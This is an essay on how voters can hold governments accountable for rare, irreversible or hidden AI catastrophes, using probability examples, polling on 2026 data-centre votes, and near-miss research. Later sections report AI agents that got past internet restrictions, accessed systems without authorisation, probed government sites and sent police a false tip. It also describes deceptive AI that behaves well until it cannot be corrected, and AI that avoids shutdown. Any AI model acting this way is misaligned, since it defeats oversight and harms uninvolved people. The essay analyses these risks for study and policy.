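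The case for governing by trial and error depends on people being able to notice a mistake, remove whoever made it, avoid repeating it and repair the damage. Rare, irreversible and unseen catastrophes each prevent a different set of these steps.

| Catastrophe | Notice the mistake | Remove those responsible | Avoid repeating it | Repair the damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | No | No | No | No |
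| Lasting loss of the power to vote rulers out | Usually | No | Only if those in control allow it | No |
| Survivable harm that people can't undo | Yes, though perhaps late | Yes, if the ruler is still in office | Often | No |

The threat of being voted out adds nothing to what a ruler would lose through human extinction, since the ruler would lose office along with everything else. Nobody would remain to learn from the mistake. In a lecture published by the Australian Treasury (2026), Andrew Leigh adds that extinction would prevent all the lives that might have followed, possibly trillions. Those future people have no vote on the risks that present rulers take.

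A society that permanently loses the power to remove its rulers may know exactly who was responsible. A coup could cause this, and so could the catastrophe in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an irreversible loss of human control over AI. If control passes to someone or something else, the ruler shares the loss. But a ruler who would stay in power has a reason to welcome the end of elections. A ruler with a 60 per cent chance of winning the next election raises their chance of staying in office by 40 percentage points by preventing it. Raising the value of office normally strengthens the voters' threat of removal, but here it strengthens the ruler's temptation to end elections.

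If people and elections both survive a catastrophe, voters can dismiss the ruler and change the policy. Parents whose children have lead poisoning can elect a council that will replace the pipes, and children born later will benefit. How much such a change helps depends on how often the same danger returns. If an engineered virus escapes and becomes a permanent human disease, stricter laboratory rules won't remove it, though they may prevent another escape. Elections could have protected the people already harmed only by making the ruler fear dismissal beforehand, and that fear is weak when the catastrophe is rare.

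Wiener (2016), in *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, concludes that the best argument for precaution against rare catastrophes is that people can't learn from experience, not that the risk is uncertain. A new drug's effects are uncertain too, but doctors can test it on a few volunteers and stop if it harms them. When a trial could itself be the catastrophe, people have to learn another way before they commit.

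### Keeping the choice open

Delaying an irreversible decision can be valuable even to someone who is indifferent to risk, because they may learn more before making it. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed this for decisions about developing wilderness.

Suppose a town can drain a marsh for farmland, which would earn 3 this decade and 3 the next. The town could never restore the marsh. The marsh earns nothing now, but its flood protection in the second decade is equally likely to be worth 10 or nothing, and a survey will show which before that decade begins.

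| Decision | If the marsh proves valuable | If it proves worthless | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drain it now | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Keep it for good | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Keep it now and decide after the survey | 10 | 3 | 6.5 |

The council does better to wait for the survey, because it can still drain the marsh if the survey shows it is worthless. If the council thought it had to choose between draining the marsh now and keeping it for good, it would drain it. Being able to use the survey raises the average value of keeping the marsh from 5 to 6.5. Economists call this extra 1.5 quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

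Without a survey, waiting would be worth only 5, so the council should drain the marsh now. The argument for delay depends on learning something in the meantime. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, notes that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive with time, whether or not anyone developed the land. If the town can learn what the marsh does only by draining some of it, it will learn nothing by waiting but might learn something by draining one corner.

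*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of companies adopting AI, supports such small trials. Greater uncertainty makes it more valuable to postpone an irreversible commitment, but it can also make a pilot more valuable if the possible losses are limited. Draining one corner of the marsh limits the losses as long as the rest stays wet, but releasing an engineered virus in one village doesn't, because the virus can spread.

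Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, recommends that regulators who know little about the size or likelihood of an irreversible harm pay to keep the option of preventing it later. Voters may not reward a ruler who follows this advice. Keeping the marsh costs the town 3 in the first decade, and people who vote before the survey is ready see only that loss. Half the time, the survey will show that the marsh was worthless, and an opponent can say that the ruler wasted ten years.

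### When delay does irreversible harm

Waiting looks cheap in the marsh example because the town loses only some income. Delay can also cause deaths, which can't be undone when the delay ends. Wiener warns that precautions against one catastrophe can increase the risk of another.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes this objection to delaying superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people, in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks superintelligence could cure the diseases and ageing that kill many of them. He compares launching it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Suppose people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 if they survive its launch. The second figure is about how long they could expect to live if they kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching it now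 would then give people longer lives on average than never launching it, as long as the chance of it killing everyone was below about 97 per cent.

Waiting may still be better than launching immediately, because people may be able to make it safer first. With 40 years left on average, a person has about a 2.5 per cent chance of dying in any one year. If launching now carries a 20 per cent risk of killing everyone, waiting a year is worthwhile if it lowers the risk below about 18 per cent. Bostrom finds that the best delay is usually less than ten years. It is short if safety improves very quickly, because the danger soon falls, or very slowly, because waiting achieves little. If the risk is extremely high and safety hardly improves, the best choice in the model is never to launch.

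These results count only the interests of people alive today. In a LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom said he would not endorse this standpoint all things considered. Anyone who also counts future generations has reason to accept a much longer delay, because the deaths it causes still leave people to have descendants, and extinction doesn't. But even on that view, a ruler who wants to justify a delay has to show that it would reduce the danger, not just that the danger is irreversible.

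Gan's model shows how much this matters for AI. In its main scenario, the most advanced system would be about 57 times as dangerous as a proposed safety limit allows. If a laboratory used all its computing power for safety research, the danger would halve every 2.9 months and reach the limit in about 17 months. If the research were only half as productive, this would take about 34 months. Gan allows only 30 months for all of development, assuming that a rival could overtake the laboratory if it took longer.

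Nobody has measured how productive safety research is, so nobody knows which of these cases is closer to the truth. A pause without safety research would leave the next system as dangerous to build as before, and people would still face the risks of the systems already in use.

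## Sorting AI catastrophes by what voters could see

Gan's model allows 30 months for developing an advanced AI system, which is less than one presidential term, so voters might have no election at which to judge how their government handled it. They would have many chances to judge how it handled other AI harms. Some AI harms meet the five conditions for judging by results almost as easily as dry taps do, and others meet none of them.

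### Driverless cars

Car crashes are common and easy to see, so people can judge driverless cars by results. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). If those drivers had three injury crashes per million miles, they would have had 810 over 270 million miles, and Waymo's cars about 146. Luck can't explain a gap that wide, though Waymo chooses the comparison and benefits from a favourable one.

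The record is less informative about deaths. American roads have a little over one death per 100 million miles driven, so ordinary traffic would have produced only about three deaths over the same distance, which is too few for a reliable comparison.

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that three Waymo cars had entered a construction closure near Burlingame. A driver had also filmed a Waymo trying to pass highway patrol cars during a traffic break. Waymo said the construction incidents had caused no collisions or injuries, and then stopped freeway rides in its other markets too. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, notes that the California halt was Waymo's second in the state that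 year.

All five conditions are easy to meet here. Anyone on the road can see a car drive badly and knows whose car it is, and the agency can change a company's permit and later reverse the change. If officials had ignored the video, an opponent could have used it against the governor. But the regulators didn't wait for an injury, and they acted against a company with a good injury record. A car can be safer than a human driver on average and still have a dangerous fault at construction sites.

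### A large attack with AI help

*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) describes several ways people could misuse AI. It could help them break into the computers of hospitals or power grids, or advise a group on making a biological weapon it couldn't otherwise make. Citizens would notice a blackout at once and an epidemic within weeks, but would find it harder to decide whom to blame.

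The WannaCry attack of May 2017, which did not involve AI, had this problem. It disabled computers across Britain's National Health Service and cost £92 million, by the official figure Bales cites. The attackers used a hacking tool leaked from the US National Security Agency (NSA), and many hospitals had not installed an update that would have protected them. Britain held a general election less than four weeks later, months before its government publicly blamed North Korea. Voters knew that hospitals had cancelled appointments, but not how much to blame foreign hackers, the NSA or their own ministers.

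After an attack with AI help, voters would also have to judge how much difference the AI had made. Suppose ten groups could make a certain weapon unaided, 30 more could make it only with help from an AI model, and all 40 are equally likely to attack. Three attacks in four would depend on AI. If stricter rules would have kept that help from half of the 30 groups, they would have prevented 15 attacks in 40. Voters who blamed a lax government for a particular attack would therefore be wrong more often than right, even though stricter rules would have prevented more than a third of such attacks.

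Technicians can restore a hospital's computers, and voters can elect a government that will tighten the rules, but neither can help the people who have died.

### A sudden loss of control

In older accounts of AI catastrophe, AI systems seize control quickly. Bales contrasts his own scenario with changes that take weeks, days or even hours, too fast for people to respond. Citizens might notice nothing unusual until it was too late to remove anyone from power, and knowing who was responsible would no longer help them.

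Elections could still help if smaller disasters came first. One reason to expect them is that companies build weaker systems before stronger ones and use both widely. A weak system that tries to steal money or avoid being switched off will probably do it clumsily, so people can stop it and learn from the attempt. Bales also thinks that accidents could become more frequent and more harmful as critical infrastructure relies more on AI.

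Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gives the best-known reason for doubting that there will be a warning. A system with dangerous aims that understood its situation would behave well until people could no longer correct it, and then turn on them. Safe and dangerous systems would therefore be equally likely to behave well at first, so voters couldn't learn from years of good behaviour whether a system was safe.

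Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, took a position between these in his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*. He expected occasional failures, such as an automated company that takes the money and disappears. But he thought society might not respond to the larger danger without a clear warning, and that if people were good at stopping small failures early, there might never be a medium-sized one to warn them. Similarly, the year 2000 computer repairs prevented the failures that would have shown they were needed.

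The minor AI incidents of 2026 show that some failures come early, but they don't show that the most dangerous kind will. Voters might also draw the wrong lesson from a smaller disaster. After an AI-assisted attack on a hospital, they would probably demand rules against misuse, but those rules might do little to prevent a loss of control. Their concern might also fade, as it did in New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina.

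Others expect public opinion to change quickly once people feel the harm. In the discussion published with Jain (2026), *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Lakshya Jain compares AI with the end of *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that had protected abortion rights in the United States. Polls had shown that overturning it was unpopular, but how badly this would hurt Republicans became clear only after it happened. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, another participant, worries that only a crisis would make AI a priority for voters. The abortion comparison is only partly encouraging. Voters could still change abortion laws after the ruling, but a change in opinion after the first AI crisis would help only if people could recover from that crisis.

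### A gradual loss of influence

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could also lose control without a crisis, a hostile AI system or any single great advance in the technology. Governments and companies have always needed people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers, which gives them a reason to treat people tolerably well. If AI fills those roles, that reason weakens, and votes may also lose much of their force. Each step follows from ordinary incentives, as when a company replaces a department with a cheaper AI system.

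Suppose an economy produces 100 a year, of which workers earn 60. Twenty years later it produces 400, and the same number of workers earn 15 per cent of that, which is still 60. If the government taxes all income at the same rate, the workers' share of its revenue falls from 60 per cent to 15 per cent. A strike that would once have ruined the government would now only inconvenience it. Yet voters who judge the government by their own pay see no change, and those who judge it by national growth see an enormous success.

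Voters in this example could re-elect every government that helped to make them powerless. They can learn almost nothing from a good record when the catastrophe is rare, but here a good record misleads them. Paul Christiano's essay had described an early version of the problem, arguing that AI would make it easier to pursue goals that people can measure, and that these would drift away from what people really want. For example, police could lower the number of reported crimes by discouraging complaints, and a voter who looked only at the figures would reward them.

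Voters would notice a gradual loss of influence more easily if it made people poor. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a pathway in which AI takes people's jobs until they can no longer afford basic necessities. Voters would notice that long before it was complete. The loss of influence therefore stays hidden only if people keep a comfortable income from wages, investments or government payments, and the voters most likely to miss it are those who share in the new wealth.

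*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios and points out that they all assume AI progress continues without interruption while people gradually lose influence. Voters who noticed early enough could interrupt this process, for instance by taxing AI companies heavily or by keeping people in certain public offices. They could vote for the same measures later, but a government that no longer needed its voters would have less reason to carry the measures out, and nobody could identify the date when it became too late.

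### Several harms at once

Bales is concerned with a polycrisis, in which several AI harms make one another worse until together they cause a catastrophe. He argues that AI will cause several distinct harms, that these will do much more damage together than they would separately, and that the total could be large enough to destroy humanity's long-term potential. He claims only that such a catastrophe is plausible enough to deserve study, not that it is inevitable.

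Blame is harder to assign when harms interact. Suppose a cyberattack on hospitals would do 10 units of damage by itself, and so would widespread false medical advice, but together they do 50 because patients no longer know where to go. Preventing either one would have saved 40. The minister for health and the minister for communications could therefore each have prevented most of the damage, and each can truthfully point to the other. Voters can dismiss the whole government, but that is a crude penalty if the next government divides the work the same way.

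Some of these harms would also damage voters' ability to judge rulers. Bales notes that AI-generated disinformation could lead people to false beliefs or make them distrust reliable sources, and that surveillance could help states identify protesters. Citizens would then find it harder to notice later harms, trace them to a ruler and organise against the ruler. Early elections would matter more than later ones in such a case, because people would still have better information and more freedom to act on it.

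### Risks that stay inside companies

An AI company could take a grave risk without harming anyone, for example by testing an unreleased model in a computer system it might escape from. If the model doesn't escape, outsiders see no sign of the risk, and the government that allowed the test looks as careful as any other.

Outsiders can't even apply the rule of three, because they don't know how many such tests there have been. The upper limit on the risk is about 10 per cent per test after 30 dangerous tests without an escape, and about 1 per cent after 300. To know which limit applies, outsiders would need the company, an employee or a regulator to tell them about the tests.

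The table applies the five conditions to all these harms.

| Harm | Does it occur? | Would citizens notice? | Could they trace it to a ruler? | In time for a vote? | Could a vote punish or correct it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless-car crashes | Often | At once | Usually | Yes | Yes, though not for those already hurt |
| Large attack with AI help | Rarely | Within hours or weeks | Partly, after an investigation | Usually, but the investigation may finish later | It could change the rules but not restore lives |
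| Sudden, permanent loss of control | Once at most | Perhaps only when it is too late | Perhaps, but to no effect | Probably not | No |
| Gradual loss of influence | Step by step | Hardly, while incomes hold up | Rarely to any one government | Yes, but the results look good | Yes at first, then less and less |
| Several interacting harms | Often, as separate harms | Yes, but perhaps not how they interact | Only partly | For the early harms | Yes, until they become a catastrophe |
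| Hidden risk with no accident so far | No | No | No | No | Only if someone reveals it |

If a hidden risk leads to an accident, it moves to another row, so voters could first learn of it through a large attack or a loss of control. For the worst rows, a vote would be most useful before the harm occurs, when voters have no result to judge.

### What voters have judged so far

Voters have mostly judged AI through data centres, the large buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. The centres use a lot of electricity, and people can see both the buildings and their own power bills.

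In November 2025, two Democrats, Peter Hubbard and Alicia Johnson, won seats on Georgia's Public Service Commission, which sets electricity prices. Its five members had all been Republicans. Axios' *2025 elections* (2025) reports that the main utility's bills had gone up six times since 2023. This looks like a clear case of judging by results, since voters saw the prices on their bills every month and could vote out the people who had approved them.

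Newsday (2025) reports that Republicans called the result a fluke because elections in Atlanta and other cities on the same day had brought out Democratic voters. They had a point, and one unusual election can't show how much the bills mattered. Bloomberg Government's *Election Shocks Underscore Power Bills as New Political Risk* (2025) notes that Democrats promising lower utility bills also won that week in New Jersey and Virginia. Those wins are only modest evidence that bills mattered, because both states already leaned Democratic and voters often turn against the president's party in off-year elections.

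The Georgia vote also came too late to stop a large commitment. Days before the new members took office, the old commission unanimously approved 10 gigawatts of new power sources. The environmental group NRDC, in *Georgia Commission OKs Largest-Ever Energy Request Dominated by Speculated Data Centers*, says that about 90 per cent of this was for expected data centres, and that the commission's staff had first recommended only about 3 gigawatts. Like Barro's politician in a last term, the two defeated members had nothing more to fear from voters. But the other three also voted to approve, so their colleagues' defeat had not deterred them.

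A year later, many Americans could vote on data centres directly. Lundry (2026), in *Data Center Doldrums*, followed 47 local measures in the elections of 3 November 2026 and found that the side favouring restrictions won 46 of them, typically with about 77 per cent of the vote. In a separate count, Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, found that it won 40 out of 41.

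Voters were less keen on procedures than on stopping particular buildings. In votes on a particular project, the restricting side averaged 79 per cent. In five votes on planning rules that did not mention data centres, it averaged 51 per cent. Its only defeat was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a rule requiring an independent review and a public hearing before large industrial projects. Five small votes are weak evidence, but they are a bad sign for AI safety, which depends heavily on reviews of dangers that are harder to picture than a building.

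Data centres may also have changed votes for Congress, but this is much less certain because poll results depend on how pollsters ask the question. Lundry compares surveys by NBC News, the Associated Press and TrueDot, whose survey OpenAI paid for. Mills adds a figure from Cygnal, a Republican polling firm.

| Survey | What people could say | Share who said it |
|---|---|---|
| NBC News | AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote | 56% |
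| Associated Press | AI data centres were crucial | About 25% |
| TrueDot, first half of sample | Candidates' positions on data centres influenced them "a lot" or "some" | 57% |
| TrueDot, second half of sample | These positions influenced them at all, before any question about how much | 33% |
| TrueDot, whole sample | Data centres were the most important issue | 3% |
| Cygnal | AI drove their vote | 1% |

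TrueDot divided its sample at random, so the gap between 57 and 33 per cent comes almost entirely from the wording. Many people will say an issue mattered somewhat if the interviewer assumes it did. In the NBC survey, 89 per cent called the cost of living a crucial or major factor, far more than named AI and data centres.

The candidates' results don't settle the matter either. According to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026), Democrats who had taken a hard line on data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost had records in favour of speeding up AI. That figure means little unless we know how many of the winners had similar records. If 80 per cent of the Republicans in close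 races had such records, about 12 of the 15 losers would have them by chance.

But Democrats who emphasised data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026). The article suggests that Democrats gained little by mentioning data centres because candidates of both parties had turned against them. Alternatively, candidates in difficult races may have been more likely to try the issue. Neither explanation shows that data centres won the election for the Democrats, who also benefited from an unpopular president.

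Voters who opposed data centres were mostly thinking of costs and their surroundings. In the TrueDot survey, 23 per cent said their main worry about data centres was higher electricity bills, and 15 per cent said it was harms from AI. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports that when University of Massachusetts researchers asked people to explain their opposition in their own words, 28 per cent mentioned the environment and 15 per cent their quality of life. Some people who fear AI may vote against a data centre because it is the only part of AI they can vote against, but few give that reason.

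This is true even though people have heard of the larger danger. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 per cent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. More of them feared people using AI to do harm (52 per cent) than AI agents acting on their own (33 per cent). Worry about jobs is just as widespread. In Gallup's 2026 poll, 79 per cent said AI would reduce the number of jobs in the next ten years, up from 73 per cent in 2025.

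Expecting AI to cause human extinction seems to have little effect on whether voters consider it a leading issue. In a survey of 3,008 voters that Jain describes, 27 per cent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 per cent of all voters put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of the sample expected extinction and left AI off their list. This means that about 7 per cent of those who expected extinction (2 of every 27) listed AI, compared with 5 or 6 per cent of everyone else.

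One explanation is that people don't fully believe what they tell pollsters about extinction. They may also have felt that they couldn't do anything about it by voting. Newsweek found that Republicans and Democrats in Congress held similar positions on AI safety on average, and differed clearly only on data centres. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) describes an Associated Press-NORC poll in which about 8 in 10 people said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, but few thought either party was better at handling AI.

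The local votes are strong evidence that Americans will act against visible harms from AI. The evidence that they will ignore an unseen risk is weaker, because no ballot measure addressed one and, in November 2026, voters who most feared human extinction had little reason to prefer one party to the other. This could change if fear of AI becomes partisan. In YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals who worry about this rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent, while the share of conservatives stayed at about 44 per cent.

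## Using near misses and incident reports as evidence

Voters who fear losing control of AI have never seen it happen, but they have read about AI agents getting past restrictions meant to stop them. Some of these incidents may be near misses, events that could have become catastrophes but did not. Voters who judge rulers only by whether a catastrophe has happened count a near miss as one more day without one and ignore whatever it revealed about the danger.

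March, Sproull and Tamuz (1991), in *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer*, asked how organisations can learn about events they rarely experience, such as a war for an army or a collision for an airline. They suggested treating history as one draw from everything that could have happened, and learning also from "near histories", the events that almost happened. An airline that has never had a collision may have had dozens of near collisions to count.

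### Counting broken safeguards

Suppose a state laboratory contains a deadly virus with an airlock, an air filter and health checks on staff, and the virus escapes only if all three barriers fail in the same year. Each barrier has a 10 per cent chance of failing each year under a careful government and a 21.5 per cent chance under a careless one. If the failures are independent, the yearly risk of an escape is 0.1³, or 0.1 per cent, under the careful government and 0.215³, or about 1 per cent, under the careless one. These are the risks from the earlier example, in which four years without a catastrophe raised voters' confidence only from 50 to 51 per cent.

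Now suppose inspectors publish every barrier failure. Three barriers over four years give 12 chances to observe one.

| Failures in four years | Chance under a careful government | Chance under a careless government | Voters' confidence that theirs is careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28% | 5% | 84% |
| 1 | 38% | 18% | 68% |
| 2 | 23% | 27% | 46% |
| 3 | 9% | 25% | 26% |
| 4 or more | 3% | 25% | 9% |

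If voters re-elect any government with at most one failure, they will keep 66 per cent of the careful ones and 23 per cent of the careless ones. Care now raises the chance of re-election by about 42 percentage points instead of 3.5. The mayor who values office at 10 would give up as much as 4.2 to guard against the catastrophe, up from 0.35. The rule is still harsh, since it removes a third of careful governments for bad luck. Voters who only want to know whether their government is careful would need about 21 years of a typical careful record to be 95 per cent sure, compared with 325 years if they counted only catastrophes.

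All this assumes that near misses and catastrophes have the same causes. Suppose instead that the virus is most likely to escape in a power cut that disables all three barriers at once, and that the careless government maintains the barriers but lets the emergency generator rust. Both governments will then report the same number of barrier failures, and voters will learn nothing about the greater danger. If voters reward low counts, they may even increase that danger by encouraging the government to move money from the generator to the barriers.

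In March 2005, an explosion at BP's oil refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers. The refinery had recorded its lowest injury rate ever the year before. The US Chemical Safety Board investigated and concluded that injury rates were a poor guide to the risk of an explosion. Managers can prevent falls and cut hands with gloves, handrails and reminders, but these measures don't stop a tower from overfilling with fuel.

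### A success or a warning

Even a near miss with relevant causes can support two conclusions. March and colleagues observed that when a pilot narrowly avoids a collision, the event is evidence both that the danger is real and that pilots can deal with it.

In the laboratory example, suppose two barriers fail in the same year and the third holds. The third barrier's success is slightly more likely under a careful government, and by itself would raise voters' confidence that the government is careful from 50 to 53 per cent. But the two failures are much more likely under a careless government, so the three results together lower that confidence to 20 per cent. Voters who see only that the virus didn't escape will therefore draw the wrong conclusion.

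People often judge a near miss as if it were a success. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and people working for NASA to rate the manager of an unmanned spacecraft project. Under time pressure, the manager had skipped checks that might have caught a design flaw. Some participants read that the mission went well, some that the flaw caused a problem but the craft survived by luck, and some that the craft was lost. Although the manager made the same decisions in every version, participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and both well above the manager who lost the craft.

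In their second set of experiments, Dillon and Tinsley tested what people do after a near miss. Participants had to decide whether to drive a Mars rover through bad weather that might wreck it. Dillon and Tinsley gave everyone the same failure data but told only some participants about earlier near misses, and those participants were more willing to take the risk. Dillon and Tinsley distinguish the risk people calculate from the risk they feel, and concluded that near misses had made the danger feel smaller without giving people any information about its true size.

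Escaping harm can justify some reassurance when the size of the risk is uncertain. Suppose a driver thinks it equally likely that storms wreck 10 per cent of rovers and that they wreck 40 per cent. After driving through three storms without damage, the driver should be 77 per cent confident in the lower figure. But a driver who already knows that the risk is 40 per cent has no reason to change that figure after three safe drives.

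People's response to a near miss also depends on how they interpret it. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) studied decisions about evacuating a house before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger and took fewer precautions, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more.

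The researchers call these "resilient" and "vulnerable" near misses. According to an article published by AIHA, an American association of workplace health specialists, people are much more likely to find near misses reassuring than alarming, and most take them for false alarms until something bad happens.

Airlines seem to react the same way, even though they have experts to study each event. *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) examined American airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found that they had fewer accidents after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but did not improve after near misses that gave no clear warning. Voters have less time and expertise than an airline's safety department, so a published count of incidents may not help them much unless it comes with an explanation of how close each one came to disaster.

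### The bombs at Goldsboro

On 24 January 1961, a B-52 bomber carrying two hydrogen bombs broke up in the air near Goldsboro, North Carolina. Three of its eight crew died. One bomb hit a field at high speed, and the other came down by parachute and landed almost intact. Each was about 250 times as powerful as the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima.

Parker Jones, a safety supervisor at Sandia National Laboratories, reviewed the accident in a secret memo in 1969. The bomb that came down by parachute had four safety mechanisms. One offered no protection in the air, and the accident had defeated two others. Jones concluded that only the fourth, a low-voltage switch, had prevented a major catastrophe. He thought it credible that a short circuit during the plane's breakup could have bypassed that switch too.

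This case resembles the laboratory with two broken barriers, and voters should have learned a lot from it, but officials denied that the bombs had put American lives in danger. In 1962 a book by the physicist Ralph Lapp gave a more alarming account, with several details wrong, and the public had no way to tell which version to believe. The memo became public only in 2013, 13 presidential elections after the accident, when *The Guardian* published a copy obtained by the journalist Eric Schlosser.

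The Goldsboro accident happened on President Kennedy's fourth full day in office, so most of the responsibility lay with the previous government. Voters could still have asked in 1964 whether its successors had made the bombs safer. People inside the government could learn from the accident. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, told a private meeting in 1963 that only the slightest margin of chance had prevented a nuclear explosion. Near misses can therefore improve a government's precautions without giving voters any better grounds for judging it.

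Officials had some reason for secrecy, because a full account would have described how the bomb's safety devices worked. They also had an interest in avoiding blame, and outsiders can't easily tell which motive kept a document secret.

### When more reports are good news

Even if every report were published, the counts would be hard to interpret. Suppose a careful laboratory has 20 safety failures in a year and finds and reports 90 per cent of them, while a careless one has 50 and finds and reports 20 per cent. The careful laboratory will publish 18 failures and the careless one 10, so a voter who assumes that fewer reports mean greater safety will prefer the careless one. Punishing high counts also gives both laboratories a reason to look less hard for failures.

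American aviation makes it safer to report a mistake than to hide it. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential reporting system for pilots, air traffic controllers and others. NASA removes the names, and the aviation regulator normally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reports it within ten days. Reports have grown from about 400 a month in the early years to several thousand, but flying has become much safer over the same period, so the increase is not usually taken as a sign that pilots have become more careless.

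A second search can show how much the first one missed. Suppose a company finds eight failures, and outside auditors who search independently find six, including four the company had already found. The company's search seems to catch about two-thirds of failures (4 of 6), so the true total is probably about 12.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude AI models got into other organisations' computer systems without permission. Claude had been told the tests were simulations without internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic found three of the cases in July by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, or records of what its models did. It later realised that the scan had missed some tests, and found a fourth case among them, from the previous January. It then widened the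 search to about 481 million transcripts and found the same four cases and nothing else as serious.

The published count rose from three to four because Anthropic searched more widely, not because its models had become more dangerous. The wider search is also some evidence that those records contain no other comparable case. It is weaker evidence than an outside audit, because Anthropic ran both searches and used its own model, Claude, to review the 9.2 million transcripts flagged in the first stage of the wider search.

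Counts also need a denominator, the number of occasions on which something could have gone wrong. Three cases in 141,000 transcripts is one in 47,000, while four in 481 million is one in 120 million. The rate fell more than two-thousandfold because Anthropic added hundreds of millions of transcripts from less risky work.

The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models, supplied a more useful denominator. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), a model called Claude Mythos 5 went beyond what the test allowed in nine of 43 runs of a hacking exercise, and affected real people and organisations. If the runs were independent, the true rate for that exercise is probably between 11 and 35 per cent. That range would greatly overestimate the rate in ordinary use, because the testers had deliberately left internet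 access on and the usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. Still, another laboratory could run the same exercise on its own model and compare the results, which isn't possible with only a list of incidents.

### The AI incidents of autumn 2026

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed further incidents from its own testing and internal use. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website and getting around limits on what it could reach, among other things. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the incidents had "minimal real-world impact" and withheld the organisations' names, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

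One organisation, Anthropic, soon identified itself. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions forbade actions such as creating accounts and making purchases, but Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the company as saying they "did not rule out form submissions".

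The police website had marked the tip as spam, so it never reached a detective. Because the spam filter belonged to the police, the fact that it stopped the tip is not evidence of how well Anthropic's own safeguards worked. The police first heard of the tip from Anthropic on 7 October, 81 days after the model had sent it. They called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic then cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour.

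The delay is probably more informative than the false tip itself, which shows only that a model did something its makers had failed to forbid. Because the tip went unnoticed for eleven weeks, it seems a more harmful action of the same kind could also have gone unnoticed for some time. The company's monitoring would also matter in a much wider range of accidents than the missing rule would.

OpenAI had paused work on its most capable models a few weeks earlier. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that an agent in a training run had got past the company's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* later dated the pause from 20 September to 1 October. The public heard about the pause towards the end of its first week. At about the same time, OpenAI said it was reviewing other incidents from the summer in which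 its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal government websites.

Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that the incidents did not appear to have disclosed any nonpublic information. Transluce, which evaluates AI systems, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack into a Department of Education website, but OpenAI had not confirmed this. KQED reports in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* that the pause was the company's second in three months.

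A company may pause because it is careful or because something has gone wrong, and one that never pauses may have safer models or may not be looking for problems. Shortly before, OpenAI had begun publishing more about its failures under a voluntary scheme, described in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which started with six reports on the previous six months. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, report that the company was also introducing a process for staff to raise safety problems internally. Six reports can't show how often its models misbehave, but later ones could show whether a failure recurs after the company says it has fixed it.

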